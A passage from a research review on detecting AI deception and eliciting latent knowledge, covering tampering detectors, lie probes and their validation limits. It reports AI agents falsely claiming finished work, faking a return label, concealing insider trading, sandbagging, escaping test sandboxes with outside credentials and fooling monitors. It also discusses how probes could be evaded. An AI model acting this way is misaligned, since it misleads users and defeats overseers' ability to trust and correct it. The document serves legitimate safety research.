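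There is less support for the claim about different reasons for agreement. Roger and colleagues think the vault programs, the stories and the text properties all have this feature, but exclusion fine-tuning worked only on the vault. Even there, they concluded that their explanation probably doesn't account for its success. When they left the untrusted positives out of this training, instead of using them to train the individual forecasts, the AUROC was 0.90, slightly above the 0.89 for the full method.

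### When the probe detects what the auditor would notice

The best technique showed a serious weakness on a variant of the stories. Roger and colleagues added a passage to each story stating whether the auditor's findings would be inconsistent and whether there would be evidence of tampering. This made failed tampering very easy to recognise, but the probe stopped working on successful tampering.

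This happens because the auditor's findings disagree in every training story labelled "tampered", so a probe can succeed by detecting that the auditor would find something wrong. Such a probe is a kind of human simulator, and it also detects nothing wrong if the AI fools the auditor completely.

The added passage is unrealistic, and some versions of the method scored 0.90 to 0.95 on these stories when the researchers trained the whole model to detect inconsistency instead of adding a probe to the forecaster. But even without such a passage, a capable AI could have good reason to work out whether its overseers would notice something. In that case, the technique would be most likely to fail on an AI that thinks carefully about getting caught.

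Roger and colleagues have several other doubts about their argument:

- Some kinds of tampering may never leave evidence, even when they fail.
- Evidence in the world is not enough, because the probe reads the predictor's activations. The predictor also has to represent the possibility that the tampering will leave traces.
- Other people may tamper too. If hackers attack the cameras and the AI protects them, the case may look much like one in which the AI successfully fakes the footage.
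- The predictor may represent unfamiliar situations so differently that it no longer uses the feature for the diamond that it used on trusted data.

A shortage of failed tampering attempts could also be a problem. Training that rewards positive measurements discourages an AI from leaving inconsistent ones, so the data might contain plenty of real and fake positives but few failed attempts. Roger and colleagues suggest that people could stage partial tampering, or that developers could train a model to tamper in a safer environment, but they tested neither. Their datasets were also fixed, so no AI was adapting its behaviour to avoid the detectors.

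### A method that needs no failed attempts

Daniels and colleagues developed a technique called ACE that could help when tampering leaves no evidence. More than one classifier can fit the trusted data, and training may not find the right one, so ACE trains two classifiers that agree on the trusted data and disagree elsewhere.

1. Train both classifiers to give the correct answer on trusted programs.
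2. Find the untrusted programs on which the first classifier is most inclined to answer "no diamond" while the second is most inclined to answer "diamond".
3. Train them to give those answers more confidently, and repeat.

Daniels and colleagues hope that the first classifier will learn to track the diamond and the second will learn to track the measurements. In these datasets the AI never tampers when the outcome is good, so whenever the classifiers disagree, the measurements should be positive and the diamond gone. This lets the researchers choose in advance which classifier to use as the detector, without correct labels from the untrusted data.

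On the vault programs, ACE came within one percentage point of the AUROC of probing for evidence of tampering. On the stories, it clearly beat the baselines but not the probe. ACE used no measurements from the untrusted data.

ACE needs an estimate of how often the two classifiers should disagree. Daniels and colleagues set the minimum at 10% of the untrusted cases, and about 10% really were fake positives. A developer would not know the true rate. In the researchers' experiments on other datasets, ACE did poorly when the true rate was lower than the assumed minimum. The two classifiers may also learn to disagree about something irrelevant, as long as both still classify the trusted cases correctly.

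### A special case of weak-to-strong generalization

Weak-to-strong generalization means getting good results from a strong model when its only supervisor understands less than it does. Collin Burns, one of the creators of CCS, and others at OpenAI studied it in 2023 by training strong language models on labels from weaker ones, which stood in for human supervisors. On some tasks, the strong model became more accurate when training also rewarded confidence, which reduced the incentive to copy the supervisor's mistakes. But they found no technique that improved results reliably.

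"Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering" describes its problem as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization. The measurements are the weak supervisor, and they would be good enough if nobody interfered with them. The supervisor's important errors therefore all come from tampering, and a detector can look for signs of it. A human supervisor can also be wrong because a question is too hard, and such mistakes need not leave inconsistent evidence. The function that doubles a number is closer to this general problem, since nobody had to tamper with a test for it to pass. The researchers therefore consider a reliable method for detecting tampering considerably more likely than one for weak-to-strong generalization in general. They admit they have no precise definition of tampering that would settle whether a given dataset has the right structure.

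Roger and colleagues argue that detecting tampering would solve the average-case version of ELK for narrow questions in nearly all cases, provided that people can measure the outcome reliably when nobody tampers. A power plant is a good candidate because its operators can check in several ways whether it is generating electricity. But this condition excludes some of the work people may most want AI to do. Measurements can only cover concrete results that appear soon enough to be useful, and people may be unable to recognise good alignment research until they have a complete solution. Even a perfect tampering detector would not catch an AI that avoided doing good research without tampering with anything.

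## Deception detectors on realistic behaviour and in deployed systems

Researchers have also tested detectors on behaviour closer to what worries developers, such as a trading bot that hides a forbidden trade from its manager, or an assistant that claims to have finished a job it abandoned. Bob's wrong answers and the faked vault measurements followed rules that the experimenters wrote, but no such rule determines which of these responses are deceptive, so someone has to read and judge them. The main studies define deception differently, and their scores do not all measure the same thing.

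### False statements, lies and deceptive acts

In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to clean up a Gmail account. The model used up its quota of queries without deleting anything, then reported that it had deleted all the eligible threads. Anyone with the execution log can confirm that the report was false, but whether it was a lie depends on what the model believed.

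*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) takes its definition of a lie from Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark by Kretschmar and colleagues. Under this definition, a model lies when it asserts something it believes to be false, and its belief is whatever it consistently asserts when not under pressure to lie. This excludes honest mistakes and invented facts about which the model has no better information.

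Strategic deception also requires a purpose. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) reserves the term for a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. The paper borrows a scale from the study of animals. A stick insect misleads predators just by its shape, and an opossum plays dead by instinct when threatened. Only a poker player's bluff is strategic, because the player chooses it for what it will make an opponent think and would play differently against someone else. Smith and colleagues class a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice with the opossum, and the quirky models that answer wrongly for Bob seem to belong there too.

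### A probe trained on instructions to deceive

Several later studies build on a probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained in 2025 on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, reuse the design on a smaller model. A system prompt describes the assistant as honest or as deceptive, and a user asks for a fact. The researchers write the start of the answer themselves, for instance "The planet Pluto was reclassified as", and stop before it becomes true or false. Because the words of the answer are the same under both prompts, a probe that reads only those words has to detect some effect of the instruction rather than whether the answer is true.

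The training labels therefore record only what the model was instructed to do, which is the weakness that Jayabahu's experiments exposed. This makes tests where nobody tells the model to deceive important. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used scenarios in which a model conceals insider trading or sandbags (deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation). *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that the probe had AUROCs above 0.96 on datasets of this kind, but that it sometimes flagged completely honest responses, and that follow-up work found it often flagged fiction and role-play.

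The labels in these tests are also open to doubt. In the insider trading scenario, the prompt casts the model as a trading bot that receives an inside tip, may trade on it against company policy, and then has to tell its boss whether it had inside information. A grader can reasonably call a denial deceptive, but the model may be acting out a character for a user who knows the story is made up.

Smith and colleagues found some evidence for this reading in MASK, a similar benchmark. One prompt makes the model a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions about its posture and steady voice. When Smith and colleagues asked it who had probably written prompts like these, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. Telling a model to stop role-playing almost always made it give its real identity again.

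A different prompt seemed to change what the model believed. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. If the prompt changed its belief, Gemini was mistaken rather than lying. That possibility is a problem for the Liars' Bench definition, because a belief measured in one conversation may not hold in the next. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers cannot check whether detectors trained on role-play work on strategic deception, because they have no examples of strategic deception they can be confident about. They don't claim that these detectors will fail.

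### Liars' Bench

Liars' Bench contains 72,863 lies and honest responses in seven datasets. Four openly available models wrote them, some under pressure or instruction and some after fine-tuning that made them lie. The benchmark sets each detector's threshold so that it flags 1% of answers to ordinary instructions. According to Al Zami and colleagues, probes trained on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions then score near chance on most of the datasets in balanced accuracy:

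$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} + (1 - \text{false-positive rate})}{2}$$

Balanced accuracy is 0.5 when a probe's sensitivity equals its false-positive rate. A probe that scores near 0.5 flags lies about as often as it flags honest answers from the same dataset.

In the hardest dataset, a model denies knowing the answers to hazardous questions that it has shown it can answer. On these denials, the benchmark's probe for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct had an AUROC of 0.12, meaning it usually scored honest answers as more deceptive than the lies. Al Zami and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the model's middle layer. Their probe separated the lies from honest answers well, but it still flagged none of the lies at the 1% threshold.

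A detector can also rank responses well on this dataset just by picking out denials of knowledge. Of Llama's 139 lies, 125 are such denials, and a rule that flags every denial has an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations. Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared responses with the same words, "I do not know the answer." For Llama, 78 of these were lies and 112 were honest.

To separate lies from identically worded honest denials, the researchers looked for a sign of whether the model knows the answer. They took 60 questions that the model can answer and 60 that nobody can, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places, and put the same denial after each one. They then used the difference between the two groups' average activations as a direction in activation space. This direction distinguished the lies from the honest denials on two of the four models and narrowly on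 a third, but not on the fourth.

This is closer to eliciting latent knowledge than a general deception probe is, and it needs no examples of lies. However, a classifier given only the question text could tell the two groups apart 95% of the time, so the direction may partly reflect the type of question. Detectors also still did poorly at strict thresholds. When Al Zami and colleagues allowed false alarms on 1% of each dataset's honest answers, none of the six detectors they compared caught more than 47% of the lies on any model.

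### Matching the probe to the deception

A single probe for all deception may be the wrong goal. Natarajan and colleagues applied the instruction-pair recipe to Gemma-2-9B and tested it on ten datasets. The standard pair of prompts gave an average AUROC of 0.689, with scores ranging from 0.984 on a game in which the model must convince someone of a falsehood to 0.374 on one part of MASK. They then trained 2,000 probes with different prompts, facts, layers and ways of choosing tokens. The choice of prompt accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance.

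So they wrote prompts for particular kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure. The single probe that did best on a small validation set averaged 0.721 across the ten datasets. Choosing the best specialised probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797. On the MASK questions where the standard probe had scored 0.374, a probe trained on dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697.

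The figure of 0.797 is optimistic because Natarajan and colleagues picked each probe by its score on the dataset being tested. A developer would have to choose a probe without knowing those scores. The researchers' experiments on synthetic data suggest that a developer who knows what kind of deception to expect can often choose well, but developers may lack that knowledge when a model does something new.

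In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) present a four-step method meant to improve a probe for a new setting without knowing what that setting is. They trained probes on role-playing scenarios with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested them on three other datasets, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o had labelled each response honest or deceptive.

1. Find the 100 directions along which the activations vary most in the role-playing data.
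2. For each direction, collect the examples with the highest and lowest values, and have a language model describe the difference between them.
3. Have the language model rate how likely that difference is to matter in other settings. Keep the directions that get the top score twice, which left 19.
4. Train the probe using only those directions.

The AUROC rose from 0.706 to 0.881 on reports about insider trading, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging. When Yoo and Skapars used labelled examples from the new setting to choose the directions, they got 0.929 and 0.832. Similarly, when Natarajan and colleagues trained and tested probes on the same dataset, the probes scored at least 0.993 on nine of their ten datasets. The activations usually contain the information needed to detect deception, but researchers often cannot find it without labels from the new setting.

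### An AUROC of 0.979 and most of the lies missed

AgentDecept tests models on long tasks in simulated applications such as email, shopping and music services. Zhang and colleagues wrote 477 versions of 257 tasks. Each version put the model under pressure, for example with a notice from someone in authority, a corrupted file or a limit on queries, but an honest report was always possible. One agent had to forward a return label for a cabinet but could not read the attachment. It wrote its own text file, gave it the original name and told the user that it had sent the printable label. That run scored higher for task completion than one in which the agent admitted the problem.

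Gemini 3.8 Flash, another Google model, judged each report against the record of what the agent had seen and done, with three votes per run. It counted a report as deceptive if the report materially misled the user, whatever the agent intended. Falsification means an explicit claim that the record contradicts. A report counts as concealment or equivocation only if the agent had already observed the problem it left out or played down. Of the runs it could decide, the judge called 24.8% deceptive for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1.7% for GPT-6 Astra and none for Claude Opus 5. Most of the deceptive reports were falsifications, so the benchmark's deception labels mainly mark checkable false statements about the agent's own work.

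Zhang and colleagues then trained probes to detect such reports. They scored each run by the highest score the probe gave to any token the agent wrote. The table shows the percentage of deceptive runs caught at thresholds that allow false alarms on 1%, 2% or 5% of neutral turns, where a turn is one step of a run.

| Target | Deceptive runs | Other runs | AUROC | Caught at 1% | Caught at 2% | Caught at 5% |
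|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsification | 37 | 295 | 0.979 | 18.9 | 56.8 | 100 |
| Any of the three types | 39 | 293 | 0.943 | 17.9 | 35.9 | 74.4 |

At the 1% threshold, the falsification probe caught only 7 of the 37 falsifying runs, despite a nearly perfect AUROC. AUROC counts every pair of a deceptive run and an honest one, and nearly all honest runs are easy to rank below the deceptive ones. But sensitivity at a strict threshold depends on the few honest runs with the highest scores.

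Suppose there are 10 deceptive runs and 100 honest ones. Three of the honest runs score higher than eight of the deceptive runs, and every other pair is in the right order. Then 24 of the 1,000 pairs are wrong and the AUROC is 0.976. If the developer accepts at most two false alarms, the threshold has to stay above the lowest-scoring of those three honest runs, and the probe catches only two deceptive runs. Accepting a third false alarm lets it catch all ten.

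Bajwa and Poesio follow earlier work in arguing that ranking is what matters for monitoring. They also point out that the same threshold can mean different things for different kinds of probe, or for familiar and unfamiliar data. These are good reasons to compare probes by AUROC in research, but they don't justify relying on it to decide whether a probe is ready to raise alarms.

The false-alarm rates in the table are also rates per turn, and the runs averaged 16 turns. If false alarms occurred independently, a rate of 2% per turn would flag $1 - 0.98^{16}$, or about 28%, of honest runs. The true figure must be much lower if the AUROC compares whole runs, as the counts suggest. Every honest run that the probe flags outranks every falsifying run that it misses, so

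$$(\text{share of honest runs flagged}) \times (\text{share of falsifying runs missed}) \leq 1 - \text{AUROC}$$

Given the 43.2% miss rate and the AUROC of 0.979, at most about 5% of the honest runs can have raised an alarm, so the false alarms must have clustered in a few runs. Even so, users would notice the false alarm rate per task, which is not the same as the 2% rate per turn.

The test has a larger limitation as evidence about latent knowledge. Gemini produced the runs, but Zhang and colleagues did not use its activations. They gave the complete transcripts to GLM-4.7-Flash, an openly available model, and applied the probes to GLM's activations. The probes could therefore find only what GLM represents when it reads the agent's words and the results of its actions, which often contradict each other. They can audit a transcript with little compute, but they could not reveal anything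 Gemini knew that was not in the transcript.

### Probes in production

Google already runs probes in a product, but they detect misuse by users rather than deception by the model. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise prompts in which a user wants help with a cyberattack. They say their findings informed the successful deployment of such probes in public versions of Gemini.

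Probes add little cost because they use activations that Gemini computes anyway, whereas having a second language model read every prompt might double the cost of running the service. The main difficulty was long prompts. A simple probe averages its scores over all the tokens, so a harmful request barely changes the average in a prompt with a million tokens of harmless code. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest one. The table compares error rates in per cent on test data that differ from the training data.

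| Error | Simple averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 1.05 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.41 | 6.71 | 14.09 |
| Short attacks missed | 13.69 | 8.58 | 8.58 |
| Attacks in long prompts missed | 99.13 | 3.03 | 6.06 |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 63.32 | 26.25 | 13.51 |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 47.56 | 42.46 | 20.65 |

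The selected probe did about as well as a full language model on several of these tests, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash for the 8% of prompts where the probe's output was least certain gave a lower overall error than using either alone, though the margins of error were wide. But the probe missed more than two in five attacks that another model had disguised as stories. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

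This is good evidence that probes can be useful at scale while using little compute, but much weaker evidence that they can elicit the truth. Cybersecurity experts can read a prompt and label it as an attack, so Kramár and colleagues could measure both false positives and false negatives. The probe replaces a reader who would be too expensive, and it needs no information that the reader lacks. In the SmartVault, it would be like a guard who checks visitors for burglary tools, whereas an ELK reporter has to say whether the diamond is there when the visitors and the video both look normal.

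Misuse probes and deception probes also face different opponents. A user who wants to defeat a misuse probe can change the prompt but not Gemini's weights. A model that lies might have learned to lie during training, and if developers trained it against a probe, it might also have learned to evade that probe.

### What developers report about their models

Much of what Anthropic publishes about its safeguards also concerns misuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, describes classifiers that block risky requests in cybersecurity and biology, and states that they will also block some harmless ones. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the safeguards on the November version of Fable as protection against misuse. Fewer false alarms on such requests would be welcome, but would not show whether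 Claude reports what it knows.

The same documents treat the model's own conduct separately, as alignment risk. In the September card for Fable and Mythos, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in which its models misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations. People learned of these incidents from what the models did. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, kept the estimate at "low".

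Anthropic tested the November models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated environment), and most of the tasks required the model to escape it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Both new models were also more likely than any other recent Claude model to express suspicion that they were being tested. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. The company says it also draws on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, outside testing and interpretability research, which studies a model's internals.

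So Anthropic does use evidence from inside its models when it evaluates them, which is reasonable because a model may behave differently when it suspects a test. This evidence supports a weaker claim than a measured sensitivity to lies would. Measuring sensitivity requires a set of lies with known labels, and Smith and colleagues explain why such a set is hard to assemble.

A model's written reasoning is another source of labels, since a model that writes out a plan to mislead someone leaves little doubt about its purpose. OpenAI said in September 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, is less monitorable. Even with perfectly readable reasoning, this method labels any deception the model doesn't write out as honest, as Smith and colleagues point out, so a detector that recognises only written plans would get a perfect score.

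### Lies that nobody noticed

Real use supplies plenty of genuine behaviour as an alternative to artificial tests. Smith and colleagues think this behaviour is worth studying, particularly where agents take actions that may contradict what they say. But they expect apparent deception in real use to be at least as hard to label as deception in constructed tests, because it has more possible explanations.

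Unnoticed lies are a more basic problem. Suppose a monitor checks a million answers and flags 200, and investigators confirm that 150 of those are lies. They now know that three quarters of the alarms were correct. If $m$ is the number of lies that the monitor missed, its sensitivity is

$$\frac{150}{150+m}$$

The detector's sensitivity is 75% if it missed 50 lies and 1% if it missed 14,850. The developer's records look the same in both cases, because the missed lies are among the 999,800 answers that raised no alarm.

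The developer could have people investigate a random sample of those answers. This gives a fair estimate of $m$ for lies that an investigation can expose, such as a claim to have deleted emails that are still in the account, and it also works for prompts that ask for a cyberattack. It fails for lies that look true to every investigator, because investigators will label them honest and count the monitor as correct for not flagging them. The developer could also plant lies and see how many the monitor catches, but that measures its sensitivity only to the lies people thought of planting.

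## Why success where the answers are known may not carry over

The validation gap is that researchers can score an elicitation method only on cases where someone knows the answer, but developers need it for cases where nobody does. Every experimental score so far depends on knowing the answers. Mallen and colleagues knew Bob's rules because they wrote them, and Roger and colleagues could look up whether each program still had its diamond. A developer who plants lies to test a monitor likewise knows where they are.

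Experiments measure how often a method fails on cases with known answers, but its value for eliciting latent knowledge depends mostly on how often it fails on cases with unknown answers. Any estimate of the second failure rate therefore rests on an argument that the two kinds of cases are alike in whatever makes the method work.

Most machine learning systems also encounter unfamiliar cases, but people tend to notice their mistakes. If a spam filter lets through a new kind of spam, the recipient sees it. A reporter's mistakes in $U$ go unnoticed, like the lies that look true to every investigator.

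### What 300 correct answers establish

Suppose a developer stages 300 thefts and the reporter reveals all of them. If it misses a fraction $p$ of such thefts, the chance of a perfect record is $(1-p)^{300}$. This falls to 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 1%. After $n$ tests without a miss, the upper limit at that confidence level is roughly $3/n$. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this rule to surgeons who have not yet had a disastrous complication with a procedure.

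Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, state the rule for independent trials. If the 300 thefts are 30 small variations on each of ten plans, and the reporter treats all variations of a plan alike, the developer has in effect run ten tests, and the limit is about 26%.

Later thefts must also come from the same distribution as the staged ones. Suppose 5% of them use tricks that no person could think of, so nobody could have staged them. The reporter might miss all of these, which puts the limit on its overall miss rate at

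$$0.95 \times 1\% + 0.05 \times 100\% \approx 6\%$$

Running 3,000 tests instead of 300 would lower this only to about 5.1%. The developer also cannot know that the share of such thefts is 5% rather than 50%.

A human simulator would pass the same 300 tests as a direct translator if the people it imitates could tell that the diamond was gone. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{translator}\mid\text{300 passes})}{\Pr(\text{simulator}\mid\text{300 passes})} = \frac{\Pr(\text{translator})}{\Pr(\text{simulator})}\times\frac{1}{1}$$

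Someone who considered a translator and a simulator equally likely before the tests should still do so after 300 tests, or after 3 million. The tests do rule out worse reporters. One that misses 5% of staged thefts at random would have about one chance in five million of passing all 300 tests. But to tell a translator from a simulator, the experimenters need a theft that they know about but the imitated person would not detect.

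### Burns's argument for methods without labels

Collin Burns thinks unsupervised methods offer a way to extrapolate from questions people can answer to questions they can't. A probe that learns from human labels has none to learn from once the questions are too hard for people to label. CCS needs only a statement and its negation, and its procedure is the same whether or not anyone knows which is true. If it finds the right answers to human-level questions without seeing any of them, then its success did not come from people's ability to label those questions. Burns concludes that such results may be meaningful evidence about harder questions.

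A researcher who replied to him mostly agreed, but thought that adding labels could only make training more likely to work. On this view, the main benefit of leaving labels out of training is that they can still be used as an independent check.

Human level may be a special point for language models, even if it is not one for the method, because they learn from text that people wrote. Burns acknowledges this. He guesses that current models represent roughly what a human would say is true but not what they themselves take to be true, and that future superhuman models may represent both. If he is right, CCS has so far succeeded by finding the feature for what a human would say, which developers will later need it to avoid. He also worries that a model's superhuman knowledge may have no connection to language, like the superhuman concepts of the game-playing system MuZero. Finally, his argument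 assumes that the model does not actively obscure its representations.

Researchers could test the extrapolation on networks that did not learn from human text, such as programs that play Go. Burns said he was working on such experiments. Success would remove one reason to think the method finds only human opinion, but researchers would still need a way to know which of the program's judgements were correct.

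### Tests under less convenient conditions

Questions that people can't answer may also differ from benchmark questions in ways unrelated to difficulty. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual benchmarks are too convenient because truth is often the most prominent feature, about half of the statements are true, and every question has a definite answer. They built datasets that each lack one of these properties.

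For each task, the methods could use unlabelled examples of that task, labelled examples of a much easier one, and a Llama 3.1 model that had only learned to predict text. The researchers used the 8-billion-parameter version for most experiments, the 70-billion-parameter version for questions without a definite answer, and both for computer commands. They compared several approaches:

- *Prompting* asks the model directly. A "bootstrapped" version puts the model's own earlier answers into the prompt as examples and repeats this several times. It is a cheaper alternative to internal coherence maximization (ICM), with similar accuracy.
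- *Unsupervised probes* use CCS or principal component analysis (PCA).
- *Easy-to-hard probes* learn from labelled comparisons of numbers.
- *Mixed probes* minimize the CCS loss on the hard questions and the errors on the easy ones at the same time.
- *Ensembles* add up the scores of 128 or 256 probes, which are either random or directions from PCA. Their weights depend on whether each probe agrees with the majority, or on how well it does on the easy questions.

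The maths problems come from GSM8K, a standard set of school-level word problems. Each problem is paired with one correct and one incorrect solution. The table gives the main results for methods that had no correct labels for the task.

| Change to the data | Result |
|---|---|
| Prompt says a professor favours one solution, chosen at random | Accuracy of most methods falls by more than 10 percentage points |
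| One solution has extra punctuation | Most stay within 5 points of their original accuracy |
| One solution is in a different tense | Most stay within 2 points |
| Political statements, asking which are factually correct | All except PCA ensembles follow political leaning more than correctness |
| Online comments, asking which are sexually explicit | All except bootstrapped prompting follow toxicity at least about as much |
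| Maths training data with only correct solutions | CCS and PCA do much worse than with balanced data |
| Maths training data with only incorrect solutions | CCS and PCA do as well or better |
| Commands, with 99% or 100% of the training data safe | No AUROC above 0.75, except 0.87 for the easy-to-hard probe on the larger model |
| Maths mixed with political opinions | All methods are about as confident on the opinions as on the maths, or more so |

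The professor's opinion resembles the views that Farquhar and colleagues gave Alice, but the political statements are a more natural test because nobody had to add anything to them. Even with a prompt about factual correctness, most methods sorted the statements by politics. Canavan and colleagues could see this because they had labels for both features. A developer without labels would see confident answers but could not tell that they tracked politics.

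The results for unbalanced training data are harder to explain. In the imaginary model used to illustrate CCS, the activation rises by 1 if a text is true and falls by 1 if it is false. If every claim in the training data is correct, all the "Yes" texts have an activation of 6 and all the "No" texts have 0. CCS subtracts each group's average, which leaves zero everywhere and removes the information about truth along with the information about which word was used. If every claim is incorrect, the activations are 4 and 2, and the subtraction again leaves zero everywhere. CCS should therefore fail in both cases, but on the maths problems it did badly only when every claim was correct. Researchers who can't fully explain why a method worked on one dataset have little basis for predicting where else it will work.

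The commands come from an experiment in which an AI agent either did a system administrator's job honestly or tried to download and run dummy malware. Each example is a sequence of ten commands. An unbalanced training set is realistic here because most real command logs are harmless. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a post about the paper, adds that performance was already low on balanced data, partly because of prominent but irrelevant features such as length. The balance did not affect the easy-to-hard probe because it never used this training data, but the probe scored only 0.67 on the smaller model. Without labelled commands, a developer with one of these models could not have told whether the probe's score was closer to 0.67 or 0.87.

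Even where the answers were known, a detector could have scored better than chance by recognising a weaker model's style. That model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones.

For political opinions, the right response is to be unsure. Canavan and colleagues measured this with

$$\text{relative confidence} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{Var}(G)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)}$$

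where $G$ is the set of scores for the maths solutions, $X$ is an equal mixture of the maths and political scores, and Var is the variance, a measure of spread. Suppose a method gives +1 to correct solutions, −1 to incorrect ones and 0 to every opinion. Its relative confidence is 1. If it gives half the opinions +1 and the other half −1, its relative confidence is 0.5. No method without correct labels reached 0.6, though some ranked the maths solutions with an AUROC above 0.8. CCS largely separated maths from politics, and bootstrapped prompting ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct.

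Combining methods helped only in some cases. PCA ensembles avoided being distracted by political leaning but not by toxicity, and no ensemble or mixed probe did well on all three challenges. Normalizing each cluster of activations separately, as *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* proposes, made little difference to CCS or PCA when the distraction was the professor's opinion.

Canavan and colleagues tested neither fine-tuning methods nor models that interfere with elicitation on purpose, and their mix of maths and political opinions is artificial. They also used known answers to choose the layer where CCS worked best on the original maths problems and to decide which end of an unsupervised probe's scale meant "true". The methods therefore had a little more help than they would get in $U$.

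Still, the failures are a problem for Burns's extrapolation to superhuman questions, because a method that loses ten points when a professor's opinion appears in the prompt is already unreliable on questions that people can answer. Canavan and colleagues worry most that such a method could fail silently, for instance when developers use it to catch AI systems breaking the law in ways that people would not notice. They add that good results on their own datasets would not rule this out, since real tasks may have difficulties that nobody has thought of.

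### Substitutes for known answers

Researchers can get closer to $U$ by using questions that experts can answer and a weaker judge cannot. The judge labels the training data and the experts score the result. A reporter that imitates the judge will repeat the judge's mistakes, so this test can expose a human simulator, but only one that simulates that judge. A reporter that says what an expert would say will pass, and a language model could learn to do this from the large amount of expert text in its training data. The test also cannot cover questions that the experts cannot answer.

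Researchers could also ask about things that nobody knows yet and check the answers later. The vault's owner might record the reporter's answers for a year and then have a jeweller examine the stone. No label could have influenced the reporter beforehand. But this check exposes only fakes that a jeweller can recognise, and a reporter that predicts the jeweller's verdict will do as well as one that reports the truth. Some answers will also be checked too late to affect the decision they were meant to inform.

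Finding out later what happened also does not establish what the model knew. If the reporter gave a wrong answer, the elicitation may have failed, or the model may not have known the right answer.

In principle, researchers can avoid this difficulty by planting the knowledge themselves. In synthetic document fine-tuning, they generate documents from a fictional world in which some claim is true, then train a model on them. If the model absorbs the claim, the researchers know what it believes and can test whether a method recovers it. Smith and colleagues began their project optimistic about this approach but became less so. Other researchers had found that the training sometimes fails to implant the belief, especially if the claim is implausible. Researchers also need the same methods to check whether the training worked as they would to check any other belief.

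Confirming that the model holds the planted belief is harder if researchers also train it to conceal that belief, because it stops expressing it. They can choose beliefs that affect other behaviour, as one group did by training models to act on a belief about the user's gender without revealing it, but this restricts the kinds of knowledge they can plant. Synthetic documents also present the claim as something people in the fictional world accept, so a probe for what people say will find it as easily as a probe for what the model believes.

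Consistency checks don't require knowing the correct answers. If a reporter answers that the diamond is on the pedestal and also that the thief has it, at least one answer is wrong, even if nobody can tell which. But false answers can be consistent too. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a reporter that treats the predictor's internal state as a random seed and uses it to pick one possible world that fits the observations. ARC devised this reporter as a counterexample to a proposal for rewarding varied answers, but it is also a problem for consistency checks. If the video fits both a safe diamond and a photograph over the lens, the reporter may pick the world with the safe diamond and answer every question as if that world were real. It would answer that the lens is clear, nobody has entered, and the diamond is in place. These answers would be consistent with one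 another and with the video even if they were all false.

These substitutes are worth using together, because failing any of them reveals a fault that developers can investigate. But a reporter could pass them all by always giving a consistent account of what the best-informed people would eventually conclude.

### When nobody can label the experiment either

In a staged theft, the experimenters know where the diamond is. Smith and colleagues argue that tests of deception detectors often lack a known answer like this, because whether a model is deceiving someone strategically depends on its beliefs and aims. One of their examples is a model that learns by trial and error to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself. The training rewards it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalises any mention of nationality. The model learns to describe the other applicants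 more critically. Experimenters can see that this fools the monitor, but the summaries alone don't show whether the model is planning to hide something or has only acquired a habit of describing some people harshly.

Observers can usually guess an animal's motive, such as food or escape, and then infer from its actions what it believes. Researchers are unsure of both the motives and the beliefs of a language model, and in a plain conversation they have no separate actions to compare with its words. Asking the model what it believes can work when it has no reason to lie, but if it is already lying, its answers may continue the lie. Researchers then have to rely on other conversations, where the model may believe something different.

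Smith and colleagues recommend experiments that vary what a model has reason to believe about its audience. They compare this to watching a dog that whines at the door and then goes out to play. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who is clearly no longer fooled, it has probably just learned that whining gets the door opened. Such experiments could provide better labels for language models, though each takes careful work.

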